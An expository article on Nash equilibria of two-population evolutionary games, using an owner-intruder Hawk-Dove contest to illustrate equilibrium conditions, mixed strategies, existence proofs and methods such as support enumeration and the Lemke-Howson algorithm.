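# Nash Equilibria of Two-Population Games and the Outcomes of Evolution

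## Two populations in different roles

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members meet and behave in one of a few set ways, with payoffs that depend on what the others do. Behaviours that earn more become more common, and as they spread they change what everyone else earns. In many encounters the two parties have different roles, such as an animal that holds a territory and one that wants it, a host and its parasite, or a seller and a buyer. Each role has its own payoffs and its own strategies, which are the behaviours available to whoever occupies it.

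The usual way to analyse such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of population states, one for each role, that are best responses to each other. One can calculate these pairs from the payoffs without knowing how behaviour spreads. Whether evolving populations end up at them varies from game to game.

### States and payoffs

The model has two very large populations, one for each role. A population's state lists the share of its members using each strategy. If 70 per cent of territory owners fight and 30 per cent avoid fighting, the state of population 1 is x = (0.7, 0.3). The state of population 2, the intruders, is y, and x and y together form the state pair (x, y). When each role has two strategies, the share of fighters among owners and the share among intruders determine the state pair, so each possible state pair is a point in a square.

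The members meet in pairs, at random, one from each population. A member of population 1 therefore meets an opponent who uses strategy j with a probability equal to that strategy's share, yⱼ. The payoff matrix A lists what a member of population 1 earns, with the member's own strategy in the rows and the opponent's in the columns. To find the expected payoff of strategy i, multiply each entry of row i by the share of opponents who use that column's strategy, and add up:

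(Ay)ᵢ = aᵢ₁y₁ + aᵢ₂y₂ + …

The population's average payoff weights these figures by the shares in x:

x·Ay = x₁(Ay)₁ + x₂(Ay)₂ + …

Population 2 has a payoff matrix B, again with its own strategies in the rows, so its strategy j earns (Bx)ⱼ and its average payoff is y·Bx. Many texts, including Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003), instead put the first role's strategies in the rows of both matrices, which transposes B.

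Strategies may also earn payoffs from encounters within their own role. For example, a father who deserts his brood waits longer for a free female if other males also desert early. The matrices C and D hold these within-role payoffs for populations 1 and 2, so strategy i in population 1 earns (Ay)ᵢ + (Cx)ᵢ. *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty, 2024) uses the term "bimatrix game" only when C and D are zero, meaning that payoffs arise only between the roles.

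In biology a payoff is a change in reproductive success. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) considered this the main justification for applying game theory to animals. Money and injury are hard to put on one scale for people, but food, wounds and lost time all affect an animal's number of offspring. He measured the value of a territory as the difference between the success an animal can expect there and in the next best place. A payoff of zero is therefore a baseline, and a negative payoff means fewer offspring than that baseline.

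All of this assumes that individuals meet at random in pairs, which makes each payoff a weighted sum. In other situations, an individual interacts with the whole population at once. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) gives the example of drivers choosing a route to work, where the delay on a road depends on how many others take it. Such payoffs need not be weighted sums, so a matrix cannot always represent them.

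### An owner meets an intruder

Male dung flies gather at cow pats to find mates, and a male that has mounted a female stays on her until she has finished laying. Other males attack him. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, note that these contests usually last a few seconds and that the male in possession usually wins. A simple model of such contests has two strategies. A Hawk fights until its rival flees or one of them is injured. A Dove displays, and flees if the rival attacks.

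Suppose the resource is worth 3 to the owner and 2 to the intruder, and injury in a fight subtracts 4 from the loser's payoff. The resource may well be worth more to the owner because, as Maynard Smith and Parker mention, it has already put time and energy into exploring a territory, settling boundaries with neighbours and building a nest. When two Hawks meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning the resource or being injured. The owner's expected payoff is (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 and the intruder's is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the resource and the Dove gets 0. When two Doves meet, neither is injured and each wins the resource half the time.

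Matrix A, payoffs to owners:

| Owner plays | Intruder plays Hawk | Intruder plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −0.5 | 3 |
| Dove | 0 | 1.5 |

Matrix B, payoffs to intruders:

| Intruder plays | Owner plays Hawk | Owner plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Now let 40 per cent of intruders be Hawks, so that y = (0.4, 0.6). A Hawk owner meets a Hawk four times in ten and a Dove six times in ten, and it expects

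0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 3 = 1.6.

A Dove owner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If 70 per cent of owners are Hawks, the owners' average payoff is 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.39.

At the same state pair, intruders face owners in state (0.7, 0.3), so Hawk earns them −0.1 and Dove earns them 0.3, with an average of 0.14. Selection here favours Hawks among the owners and Doves among the intruders. Each change strengthens the other, because fewer Hawk intruders make fighting safer for owners and more Hawk owners make it riskier for intruders.

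The state (0.7, 0.3) can mean either that seven owners in ten always fight or that every owner fights seven times out of ten. An opponent who meets a random owner cannot tell the difference, and the expected payoffs are the same. The dynamic models usually assume that each individual has one fixed strategy.

### One population or two

The same animal may own a territory one year and invade one the next, so owners and intruders need not be biologically separate populations.

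The simplest version has no roles. All members of one population have the same strategies and payoff matrix, and an individual cannot act differently when it is the owner, perhaps because there are no owners yet. If the resource is worth 2 to everyone and a lost fight costs 4, the only equilibrium has a Hawk share of 2/4, or one half, by the formula Sandholm gives (value divided by cost). A quarter of all meetings are then fights, and the average payoff is 0.5.

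Members of a single population may also take two roles in turn, so each strategy must be a plan for both. Hawk and Dove give four plans, such as HD, meaning "Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder". *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Kohli and Haslam, 2017) tabulates what each plan earns against each of the others when an individual is equally likely to hold either role. With a value of 2 for both roles and a cost of 4, members of an all-HD population earn 1 on average, twice what they would earn in the population without roles, because they never fight. A deviant that always plays Hawk earns (3 × 2 − 4)/4 = 0.5. One that always plays Dove also earns 0.5, and one that reverses the plan earns 0.

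In the third setting the populations really are separate, as with a host and its parasite. Individuals and their descendants always keep the same role, so selection in each population acts only on how its members behave in that role.

Whether owners and intruders come from one population or two can decide which way evolution goes. Suppose that the values are again 3 for owners and 2 for intruders, and that half of a role-switching population plays HD and half plays the reverse plan, DH. Half of all owners are then Hawks, and so are half of all intruders. The shares are the same in a population where half the individuals always play Hawk and half always play Dove, but the two populations evolve differently. At these shares a Hawk owner earns 1.25 and a Dove owner 0.75, while intruders earn 0.5 either way. In the first population HD therefore spreads, and Hawk intruders become rarer. In the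 second, the pure Hawks spread because they do better as owners, so Hawk intruders become more common even though playing Hawk as an intruder has no advantage. If owners and intruders were two separate populations, the share of Hawk intruders would not change at that moment.

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that if what individuals do as owners is statistically independent of what they do as intruders, the strategy shares in the two roles of one population follow the same equations as two separate populations, apart from the speed at which each role changes. A population that has this independence keeps it.

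Males and females fall between the two settings. They are different individuals with different strategies, but a male may carry an unexpressed female strategy and pass it to his daughters. Taylor (1979) pointed out this problem with his own model in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies with Two Types of Player*, noting that an exact model has to track the share of individuals with each combination of male and female strategies, unless the two are independent. Treating the sexes, or owners and intruders, as two populations is therefore an approximation, and it is good only when the strategies for the two roles are roughly independent.

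### From Nash's thesis to asymmetric contests

The idea of an equilibrium between populations goes back to Nash's 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis, which offers two interpretations of his equilibrium. In the familiar one, rational players know the game and work out what to do. In the other, which Nash called the "mass action" interpretation, each position in the game has its own population, and one member of each is drawn at random for every playing. The participants need not understand the game or reason in any complicated way, but they learn from experience how well their own strategies do. Nash supposed that each strategy has a stable average frequency in its population, and argued that people with such experience will use only the strategies with the highest average payoff. Every strategy in use is then a best response to the frequencies in the other populations, which is the condition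 for an equilibrium.

The argument assumes the frequencies have already settled, so it leaves open whether they ever do. Almost no one read it, either. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a seminar for Nash's Nobel prize, note that Nash put neither interpretation in any other publication, including *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), the article from which most people learned the theory.

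Biologists independently arrived at much the same picture. They wanted to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so seldom use them on each other, and a common answer in the 1950s was that killing would harm the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed an explanation based on individual advantage. In a population whose members display but hit back when attacked, an animal that attacks too readily gets hurt more often than the others. They called a strategy that resists invasion in this way an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Maynard Smith traced the approach to earlier work by William Hamilton and Robert MacArthur on the ratio of sons to daughters. According to Reinhard Selten, who prepared his Nobel seminar talk with Peter Hammerstein, Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know how their concept related to Nash's.

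Most of these early models set equals against each other. In 1974, Maynard Smith began to move away from this with a model of contests that the more persistent animal wins. He observed that rational players would toss a coin to avoid the wait. A visible difference between the contestants, such as who arrived first, can serve the same purpose as the coin even if it has no effect on who would win a long contest. He and Geoffrey Parker then analyzed differences in what the contestants stand to gain and in how well they fight. They found a stable convention in which the animal with more to gain or the better chance in a fight wins, and sometimes also a stable "paradoxical" one in which that animal gives way. When the contestants differed in what they stood to gain, a population that began by ignoring the difference could evolve the first convention but not the second.

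In their models an individual could be in either role. Taylor, a mathematician, gave each type of player its own strategies and its own population state. Biologists had begun to model mothers and fathers who may desert their young, but had not agreed on what stability meant for two types at once. Taylor and Jonker's *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978) had already introduced the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. Selten's *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978), a working paper published in 1980, proved that no mixture of strategies can be evolutionarily stable when players always meet in different roles. Taylor's model of desertion does have a stable mixture, in which some males leave at once and the rest stay for a fixed time. Its males compete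 with one another for free females, so a male's payoff depends on the state of both populations.

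## What makes a pair of states a Nash equilibrium

Nash's condition for populations, that every strategy in use is a best response to the frequencies on the other side, amounts to two inequalities. Write (x̂, ŷ) for the state pair to be tested. It is a Nash equilibrium if

x̂·Aŷ ≥ x·Aŷ for every state x, and

ŷ·Bx̂ ≥ y·Bx̂ for every state y.

The left side of the first inequality is the average payoff in population 1. The right side is the average payoff of a few newcomers to population 1 who have some other mixture of strategies, x, and meet the same opponents. The inequality holds if no newcomers can earn more than the residents. The second inequality is the same test for population 2.

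Both inequalities must hold at once, because each population's best response depends on what the other population does. Take the contest between owners and intruders again, with a resource worth 3 to the owner and 2 to the intruder and an injury that costs 4. Suppose that 30 per cent of owners and 75 per cent of intruders are Hawks. Against these intruders a Hawk owner earns 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 3 = 0.375, and a Dove owner earns 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so no other mixture of owners does better and the first inequality holds. But against these owners a Hawk intruder earns 1.1 and a Dove intruder only 0.7, so the second inequality fails. Hawks therefore spread among the intruders, and once their share passes 75 per cent, Dove owners earn more than Hawk owners and the owners' state is no longer a best response.

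When payoffs arise only between the roles, the two tests can be merged into one, which requires only that the residents earn at least as much in total across both populations as any pair of newcomers. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, proved that this condition is as strong as the separate tests, even though a loss in one population could offset a gain in the other. Suppose some state x earned more than x̂ against ŷ. Then x, paired with newcomers to population 2 who behave exactly like its residents, would earn more in total than the residents, so the merged test would fail too.

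### Why pure strategies are enough

A population has infinitely many possible states, but there is no need to compare x̂ with all of them. The payoff of any state x against ŷ is

x·Aŷ = x₁(Aŷ)₁ + x₂(Aŷ)₂ + …,

a weighted average of what the single strategies earn. An average cannot be larger than the largest of the numbers that go into it, so no mixture earns more than the best single strategy. Nash used this in 1951 to reduce the condition to a comparison with pure strategies, meaning states in which everyone does the same thing. The state x̂ is a best response to ŷ exactly when

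x̂·Aŷ = the largest of (Aŷ)₁, (Aŷ)₂, …

A weighted average of numbers equals the largest of them only if every number with a positive weight equals the largest. The strategies with positive weight in x̂ are the ones someone in the population uses, and together they form the support of x̂. At an equilibrium, therefore, every strategy in the support earns the same payoff, and no strategy outside it earns more, though some may earn as much. The rule also holds for population 2, with payoffs Bx̂. Conversely, if both populations satisfy the rule, the pair is an equilibrium.

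The earlier example, in which 70 per cent of owners and 40 per cent of intruders are Hawks, is not an equilibrium, because owners use both strategies even though Hawk earns them more.

### The three equilibria of the contest

Let x₁ be the share of Hawks among owners and y₁ their share among intruders. A Hawk owner expects −0.5y₁ + 3(1 − y₁) and a Dove owner 1.5(1 − y₁). The difference in Hawk's favour is

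1.5 − 2y₁,

so Hawk is better for owners when fewer than three quarters of intruders are Hawks, and Dove is better when more are. For intruders the difference is

1 − 2x₁,

so Hawk is better for them when fewer than half of the owners are Hawks.

If y₁ is below 3/4, all owners must be Hawks, and then all intruders must be Doves. That makes y₁ equal to 0, which is consistent. If y₁ is above 3/4, all owners must be Doves and all intruders Hawks, which is also consistent. If y₁ is exactly 3/4, owners earn the same as Hawks or Doves, so any mixture is a best reply for them. But the intruders are using both strategies, and by the support rule this is possible only if x₁ is exactly 1/2.

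| Hawks among owners | Hawks among intruders | Owners' average payoff | Intruders' average payoff | Meetings that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | none | 3 | 0 | none |
| none | all | 0 | 2 | none |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 3/8 |

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changes on one side. If everyone in both populations played Dove, owners would earn 1.5 and intruders 1, which is much better for both than the mixed pair. All-Dove is still not an equilibrium, because a single Hawk in either role would earn twice as much as the Doves in that role.

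Maynard Smith and Parker called the pair in which owners fight and intruders retreat the "common-sense" convention, and the other pure pair, in which owners retreat and intruders fight, the "paradoxical" one. The paradoxical convention may occur in nature. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of course notes, repeats John Maynard Smith's example of *Oecobius civitas*, a spider that lives in groups, as a species in which owners give way to intruders.

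When the resource is worth V to both sides and an injury lowers a player's payoff by C, with C greater than V, the game has the same three kinds of equilibrium. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) reports that in the mixed equilibrium the share of Hawks is V/C in both roles and the average payoff is (1 − V/C)(V/2), the same as in the population without roles.

### Why the side with less to gain fights more

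At the mixed pair, three quarters of the intruders fight but only half of the owners do, although the resource is worth more to the owners. The owners also get a lower average payoff than the intruders.

This follows from the third case above. The intruders' Hawk share must be the one at which owners earn the same from fighting and from avoiding a fight, and the owners' Hawk share must be the one at which intruders do. The resource is worth 3 to owners but only 2 to intruders, so it takes a larger share of Hawks among intruders to offset what owners can gain by fighting. In general, the intruders' Hawk share is the owners' value divided by the cost of injury, here 3/4, and the owners' Hawk share is the intruders' value divided by that cost, here 2/4.

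In *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, Rasmusen (1996) gives an example of a server who chooses between forehand and backhand. The receiver's equilibrium probability is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 when one of the receiver's own payoffs rises to 90. He attributes this to the receiver's aim of giving the server no reason to settle on one strategy. Individuals in a population have no such aim, and a Dove owner would lose nothing by becoming a Hawk. Both kinds of intruder do equally well only when half the owners are Hawks, but the owners' own payoffs do not keep the share at one half. A later section on dynamics considers whether selection does.

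This feature of mixed equilibria has troubled economists because it seems to imply that incentives don't affect the people they are meant to influence. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed that it fails if a policy-maker moves first, and that when everyone moves at once it holds only for sufficiently small changes in payoffs and when the policy-maker has a discrete set of options. The contest shows why the size of the change matters. If the resource's value to owners rises from 3 to 3.5, the share of Hawk intruders rises to 7/8 and the share of Hawk owners stays at one half. If the value rises above 4, an owner gains more from winning than it loses from an injury, so Hawk is better for owners whatever the intruders do. The mixed pair and the paradoxical pair then disappear, leaving only the equilibrium in which all owners fight.

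We can also see the exchange of payoffs by treating each matrix as a game within one population. Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues proved in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2018) that if both populations use all their strategies at an equilibrium (x̂, ŷ), then ŷ is an equilibrium of the one-population game with matrix A, and x̂ of the one with matrix B. For example, in a single population where everyone had the owners' payoffs, three quarters would be Hawks at equilibrium, the same share as among intruders at the mixed equilibrium of the two-population contest. The correspondence requires both populations to use the same set of strategies, so it does not extend to every pure pair. All owners playing Hawk and all intruders playing Dove is an equilibrium, but all playing Dove is not an equilibrium in a single population with the owners' payoffs, because a Hawk would earn 3 there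 and a Dove 1.5.

### Strict and weak equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is strict if each state is the only best response to the other, so that any newcomer with a different strategy earns less. If a different strategy would earn just as much in at least one population, the equilibrium is weak. An equilibrium is mixed if at least one population uses several strategies.

A strict equilibrium is always pure, so every mixed equilibrium is weak. Suppose that x̂ has two strategies in its support. By the support rule, both earn the highest payoff available against ŷ. A state in which everyone uses just one of them would then earn as much as x̂, so x̂ is not the only best response and the equilibrium is not strict.

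In the contest, both pure equilibria are strict. Where owners fight and intruders retreat, an owner that switched to Dove would get 1.5 instead of 3, and an intruder that switched to Hawk would get −1 instead of 0. Where intruders fight and owners retreat, an owner that switched would get 0.5 less, and an intruder that switched would get 1 less.

Pure equilibria need not be strict, though. In one of the small examples at the end of Nash's article, each side has two strategies, and both players earn 1 if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. If everyone uses the second strategy, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But nobody would lose by switching either, and as soon as a few members of one population use the first strategy, those in the other do better to use it too. Nash listed this pair as an example of instability. Similarly, according to *Evolution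 and the Theory of Games*, when the value of the resource equals the cost of injury for both sides in the owner-intruder contest, fighting on both sides is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because against a Hawk both fighting and retreating bring an expected payoff of 0.

### Mixed states without dice

If every animal keeps one strategy for life, a mixed state is a mixture of different kinds of individual, and the support rule requires all the kinds within a population to be equally successful.

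Maynard Smith and Parker reported a case where one can check the rule of equal payoffs, in dung flies, whose males wait for females at cow pats. Most unmated females arrive while a pat is fresh. If most males left early, a male who stayed would mate with every female that still came, and if most males stayed, a male would do better to fly off in search of a fresher pat. Staying times vary a great deal, and under the observed distribution early and late leavers can expect the same number of matings. These males all compete with one another in a single role, so the case is evidence for the rule of equal payoffs but not for an equilibrium between two populations. We also can't tell from the distribution whether the males differ, because it would look the same if all of them had the same constant chance of leaving at any moment.

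In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, John Harsanyi pointed out that a player at a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many alternative best replies, which makes such equilibria "potentially unstable". He had shown earlier that almost all equilibria can be interpreted as strict equilibria in pure strategies of a slightly different game in which payoffs fluctuate at random.

In the contest, suppose that every animal gets a small extra payoff from fighting, positive for some and negative for others, and that these extras are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 in each population. An owner now fights if 1.5 − 2y₁ plus its own extra is above zero, and an intruder fights if 1 − 2x₁ plus its own extra is above zero. The shares consistent with both rules are 47.5 per cent Hawks among owners and 75.3 per cent among intruders. If the extras are ten times smaller, the shares are 49.7 and 75.0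 per cent. As the differences between individuals shrink, the shares get closer to the mixed pair of the original game, yet almost every individual has a single best strategy.

### When payoffs also arise within a role

If owners also earn payoffs from meeting other owners, and intruders from other intruders, the matrices C and D enter the condition:

x̂·(Aŷ + Cx̂) ≥ x·(Aŷ + Cx̂) for every x, and

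ŷ·(Bx̂ + Dŷ) ≥ y·(Bx̂ + Dŷ) for every y.

Dubey and colleagues use this form in their 2024 paper. The newcomers x on the right-hand side meet the residents x̂ rather than one another, because they are too few to change what an individual can expect to meet. The payoff is still a weighted average over the newcomers' strategies, so the comparison with pure strategies, the support rule and the proof that strict equilibria are pure carry over, with the total payoff (Aŷ + Cx̂)ᵢ in place of (Aŷ)ᵢ.

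When animals also meet members of their own role, each role's equilibrium mix no longer depends only on the other role's payoffs. Suppose that each animal has one additional meeting with a member of its own role, and that two Hawks who meet in this way lose 0.5 each. Hawk's advantage is now 1.5 − 2y₁ − 0.5x₁ for owners and 1 − 2x₁ − 0.5y₁ for intruders. Both are zero when one third of owners and two thirds of intruders are Hawks. If the resource's value to owners then rises from 3 to 3.5, the intruders' Hawk share rises to 0.8, while the owners' share falls to 0.3 even though the resource is worth more to them. Within-role payoffs also affect whether a mixed pair can be stable, as a later section explains.

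### Why there is always an equilibrium

Some games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose two populations each choose between two options. Population 1 earns 1 when their choices match, population 2 earns 1 when they differ, and each earns 0 otherwise. In every pure pair, one population would earn more by switching. The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which both populations split evenly between the two options. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed.

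His 1951 proof starts from a rule that turns any state pair into a new one. For each strategy of population 1, calculate its gain, which is the amount by which it beats the population's average, or zero if it does not:

gᵢ = max(0, (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay).

Then add each gain to the strategy's share and rescale so that the shares again add up to 1:

new xᵢ = (xᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + g₂ + …).

The same calculation applies to population 2. If 70 per cent of owners and 40 per cent of intruders are Hawks, Hawk owners earn 0.21 more than the owners' average of 1.39, so their share rises to (0.70 + 0.21)/(1 + 0.21), or about 75 per cent. Among intruders, Doves earn 0.16 more than average, so the Hawks' share falls to 0.40/(1 + 0.16), or about 34 per cent.

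The state pairs that this rule leaves unchanged are exactly the Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, no strategy earns more than its population's average, so all gains are zero and the shares stay the same. Conversely, suppose the shares stay the same. In each population, some strategy in use must earn no more than the average, so its gain is zero and its new share is its old share divided by 1 + g₁ + g₂ + …. The two shares can be equal only if all the gains are zero. Then no strategy earns more than the average, so each population's state is a best response to the other's.

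Nash used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that an unchanged pair exists. By this theorem, a continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded region without holes or dents into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. With two strategies in each role, the region is the square of possible state pairs. With more strategies it has more dimensions, but the theorem still applies. The argument also works when there are payoffs within the roles, since it only requires payoffs to vary continuously with the states.

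Nash's rule is a device for the proof, and Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a proof for games within one population that stays closer to biology. They add a small, constant inflow of every strategy, at a rate ε, to the replicator equation. The inflow keeps all n strategies present, and a version of Brouwer's theorem shows that there is a state where the shares do not change. At that state no strategy can beat the average by as much as nε, since its share would then be growing. As ε shrinks towards zero, these states approach at least one state where no strategy beats the average, which is an equilibrium. A refinement of the argument shows that the number of equilibria is odd if none of them is a borderline case.

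## Computing the equilibria from the payoff matrices

The two conditions for an equilibrium involve only payoffs and population states, not how individuals acquire their strategies, how fast the shares change or where the populations started. In a bimatrix game, the matrices A and B are therefore enough to find every equilibrium.

A form of the conditions that von Stengel (2002) uses in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* makes the calculation easier to see. Let u be the highest payoff that any strategy in population 1 earns against y, and call u − (Ay)ᵢ the shortfall of strategy i. No share and no shortfall can be negative, and the shares add up to 1. All of these are linear conditions. The support rule adds that a strategy in use has no shortfall, so for every strategy

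xᵢ · (u − (Ay)ᵢ) = 0.

Population 2 has the same condition, with its own highest payoff v and the payoffs Bx. The products of share and shortfall are the only nonlinear part of the problem, and in each one the share or the shortfall must be zero. Guessing which strategies are in use therefore leaves only linear equations and inequalities.

### Guessing the supports

Support enumeration tries the guesses one after another. In the version that von Stengel (2021) gives in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, the steps are:

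1. Choose a set I of strategies for population 1 and a set J of the same size for population 2.
2. Look for a state y that uses only strategies in J and gives every strategy in I the same payoff, u.
3. Look for a state x that uses only strategies in I and gives every strategy in J the same payoff, v.
4. Keep the pair (x, y) if no share is negative, no strategy outside I earns more than u, and no strategy outside J earns more than v.

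If each set has k strategies, step 2 has k + 1 unknowns (the k shares and u) and k + 1 equations, because k strategies must earn u and the shares must add up to 1. These equations normally have one solution. The equations for y contain only population 1's payoffs, and the equations for x contain only population 2's, so each side's mixture at an equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs.

The two sets have the same size at every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game, and almost all bimatrix games are nondegenerate. A game is nondegenerate if a state that uses k strategies never has more than k pure best responses. At an equilibrium (x, y), every strategy used in x is a best response to y, so x uses at most as many strategies as y. The same argument with the populations exchanged shows that y uses at most as many as x, so the two numbers are equal.

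### A game with three equilibria

Oyama (2016), in *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic Form II*, teaches the method with a game in which population 1 has three strategies and population 2 has two. One table can hold both sets of payoffs, with population 1's strategies as rows and population 2's as columns. The first number in each cell is population 1's payoff and the second is population 2's.

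| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of supports, but only nine have equal sizes. Six of the nine are pure pairs, which one can check from the table. Row 1 with column 1 is an equilibrium, since 3 is the highest first number in column 1 and the highest second number in row 1. In each of the other five, one population would gain by switching. With row 3 and column 2, for example, population 2 earns 1 but would earn 3 by switching to column 1.

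The other three guesses combine two rows with both columns. If y₂ is the share of population 2 that uses column 2, the rows earn

3, 2 + 3y₂ and 6y₂.

The columns earn 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃, which are equal when x₁ + 2x₃ = 4x₂.

| Rows in use | Share of column 2 at which the rows tie | Shares of rows at which the columns tie | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 4/5, 1/5, 0 | yes |
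| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 2, 0, −1 | no |

When rows 1 and 2 tie, both earn 3 and row 3 earns 2. When rows 2 and 3 tie, both earn 4 and row 1 earns 3. Both pairs therefore pass the last step. The guess with rows 1 and 3 fails because it requires a negative share, and also because the unused row 2 earns 3.5 when those rows tie at 3.

### Best-response regions

Drawing each population's states and marking the best responses to them gives the same three equilibria. Population 2's states lie on a line from all column 1 to all column 2. Row 1 is the best response on the first third of the line, row 2 on the middle third and row 3 on the last third. Population 1's states fill a triangle with one row at each corner. A straight line separates the region around the row 2 corner, where column 2 is the best response, from the rest of the triangle, where column 1 is best.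 This dividing line starts a fifth of the way from the row 1 corner to the row 2 corner and ends a third of the way from the row 3 corner to the row 2 corner.

Von Stengel gives each state a list of labels. A strategy is a label of a state if the state's own population does not use it, or if it is a best response to that state. A pair of states is an equilibrium exactly when every strategy is a label of at least one of the two, because then no strategy is both in use and inferior. Normally only a few states have enough labels to be part of an equilibrium, and here they are the corners and the points where a region's boundary meets an edge.

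| State of population 2 (columns 1, 2) | Its labels | Labels still needed | State of population 1 that has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | row 1, column 2 | row 2, row 3, column 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | row 1, row 2 | row 3, column 1, column 2 | 4/5, 1/5, 0 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | row 2, row 3 | row 1, column 1, column 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | row 3, column 1 | row 1, row 2, column 2 | none |

The point where rows 1 and 3 tie is missing from the table because row 2 is better than both there, so that point is not on the boundary of any region. Checking only these special points avoids the work that support enumeration spends on ties between inferior strategies. For example, if population 1 has 50 strategies and population 2 has two, there are at most 51 points to check for population 2, compared with 1,275 supports of one or two strategies for population 1.

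Vertex enumeration does the same for games that are too big to draw. If necessary, one first adds a constant to all payoffs so that best responses always earn a positive payoff. One then divides each state by the best payoff the other population can get against it. The rescaled states of population 2 satisfy Ay ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0, and those of population 1 satisfy Bx ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0. These inequalities describe two solid figures with flat faces. Each face corresponds to a label, and the points to check are the corners. *Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games* (Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that lists the corners of only one figure and then looks for matching parts of the other.

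This saves a lot of work, but the amount still grows exponentially. With n strategies in each population, von Stengel estimates that there are about 4ⁿ support pairs and at most about 2.6ⁿ corners. With 15 strategies in each population, the limit of the online solver *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, there are about 155 million pairs of equal-sized supports.

### Following a path to one equilibrium

Lemke and Howson found a way in 1964 to reach one equilibrium without listing all the candidates. Their method lets a single strategy break the support rule and makes one forced change after another until no strategy breaks it. In the example, let the exception be row 2:

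1. Put all of population 1 on row 2. The best response of population 2 is column 2, which earns 6 against 2.
2. Put all of population 2 on column 2. The best response of population 1 is now row 3, which earns 6 against 5, so everyone in population 1 is using an inferior strategy.
3. Move members of population 1 from row 2 to row 3 until column 1 does as well as column 2. This happens when two thirds of them use row 3.
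4. Move members of population 2 from column 2 to column 1 until row 2 does as well as row 3. This happens when one third of them use column 1.

Row 2 is now a best response, so the pair is the equilibrium with rows 2 and 3. The path does not predict how the populations would evolve, because it starts from an artificial point where neither population has any members, and in step 4 population 2 changes although both columns earn the same payoff.

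The method cannot get stuck. At each stop that is not an equilibrium, exactly one strategy is a label of both states, and the path can continue by dropping that label from either state. One of these choices leads back to the previous stop, so only one leads forward. The path also cannot return to an earlier stop, since that stop would then have a third way out. There are finitely many stops, so the path must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium. This proves without Brouwer's theorem that every nondegenerate bimatrix game has an equilibrium.

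The argument also shows why the number of equilibria is odd. With row 2 still as the exception, every path of this kind has two ends, wherever it begins, so the total number of ends is even. One of these ends is the artificial starting point and the rest are the equilibria, which leaves an odd number of equilibria. In the example, a second path joins the two equilibria that the first one misses. It starts at row 1 with column 1. A fifth of population 1 moves to row 2, which makes the columns tie, and then a third of population 2 moves to column 2, which makes rows 1 and 2 tie.

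A different exception can lead to a different equilibrium. If the exception is row 1, the method reaches row 1 with column 1 in two steps. But in some games, the method can't reach every equilibrium from its starting point. Von Stengel mentions a game by Robert Wilson, with three strategies on each side, in which every exception leads to the same equilibrium, although the game has two others.

Degenerate games can have an even number of equilibria, or infinitely many. In Nash's small example from the previous section, both sides earn 1 if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. This game has exactly two equilibria, because both strategies are best responses to the other side's second strategy. If all payoffs are zero, every state pair is an equilibrium. Degenerate games are rare among payoff tables with arbitrary numbers, but common when some strategies differ only in situations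 that never arise, as in the ultimatum game discussed later.

Lloyd Shapley, who gave the method its geometric form, defined an index of +1 or −1 for each equilibrium of a nondegenerate game. The artificial starting point counts as −1, and the two ends of any path have opposite indices. The equilibrium with rows 2 and 3 and the pure equilibrium can both be reached from the starting point, so both have index +1, and the one with rows 1 and 2 has index −1. The index is one of the few things we can calculate from the matrices that bear on evolution. According to *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026), an isolated equilibrium can be asymptotically stable only if its index is +1, for dynamics that meet certain conditions. Under those dynamics, neither the mixture of rows 1 and 2 nor the mixed pair in the contest between owners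 and intruders can be asymptotically stable. An index of +1 does not guarantee stability, however. The game in which one side wants to match and the other to differ has a single equilibrium, which must have index +1, but the replicator equation does not lead to it.

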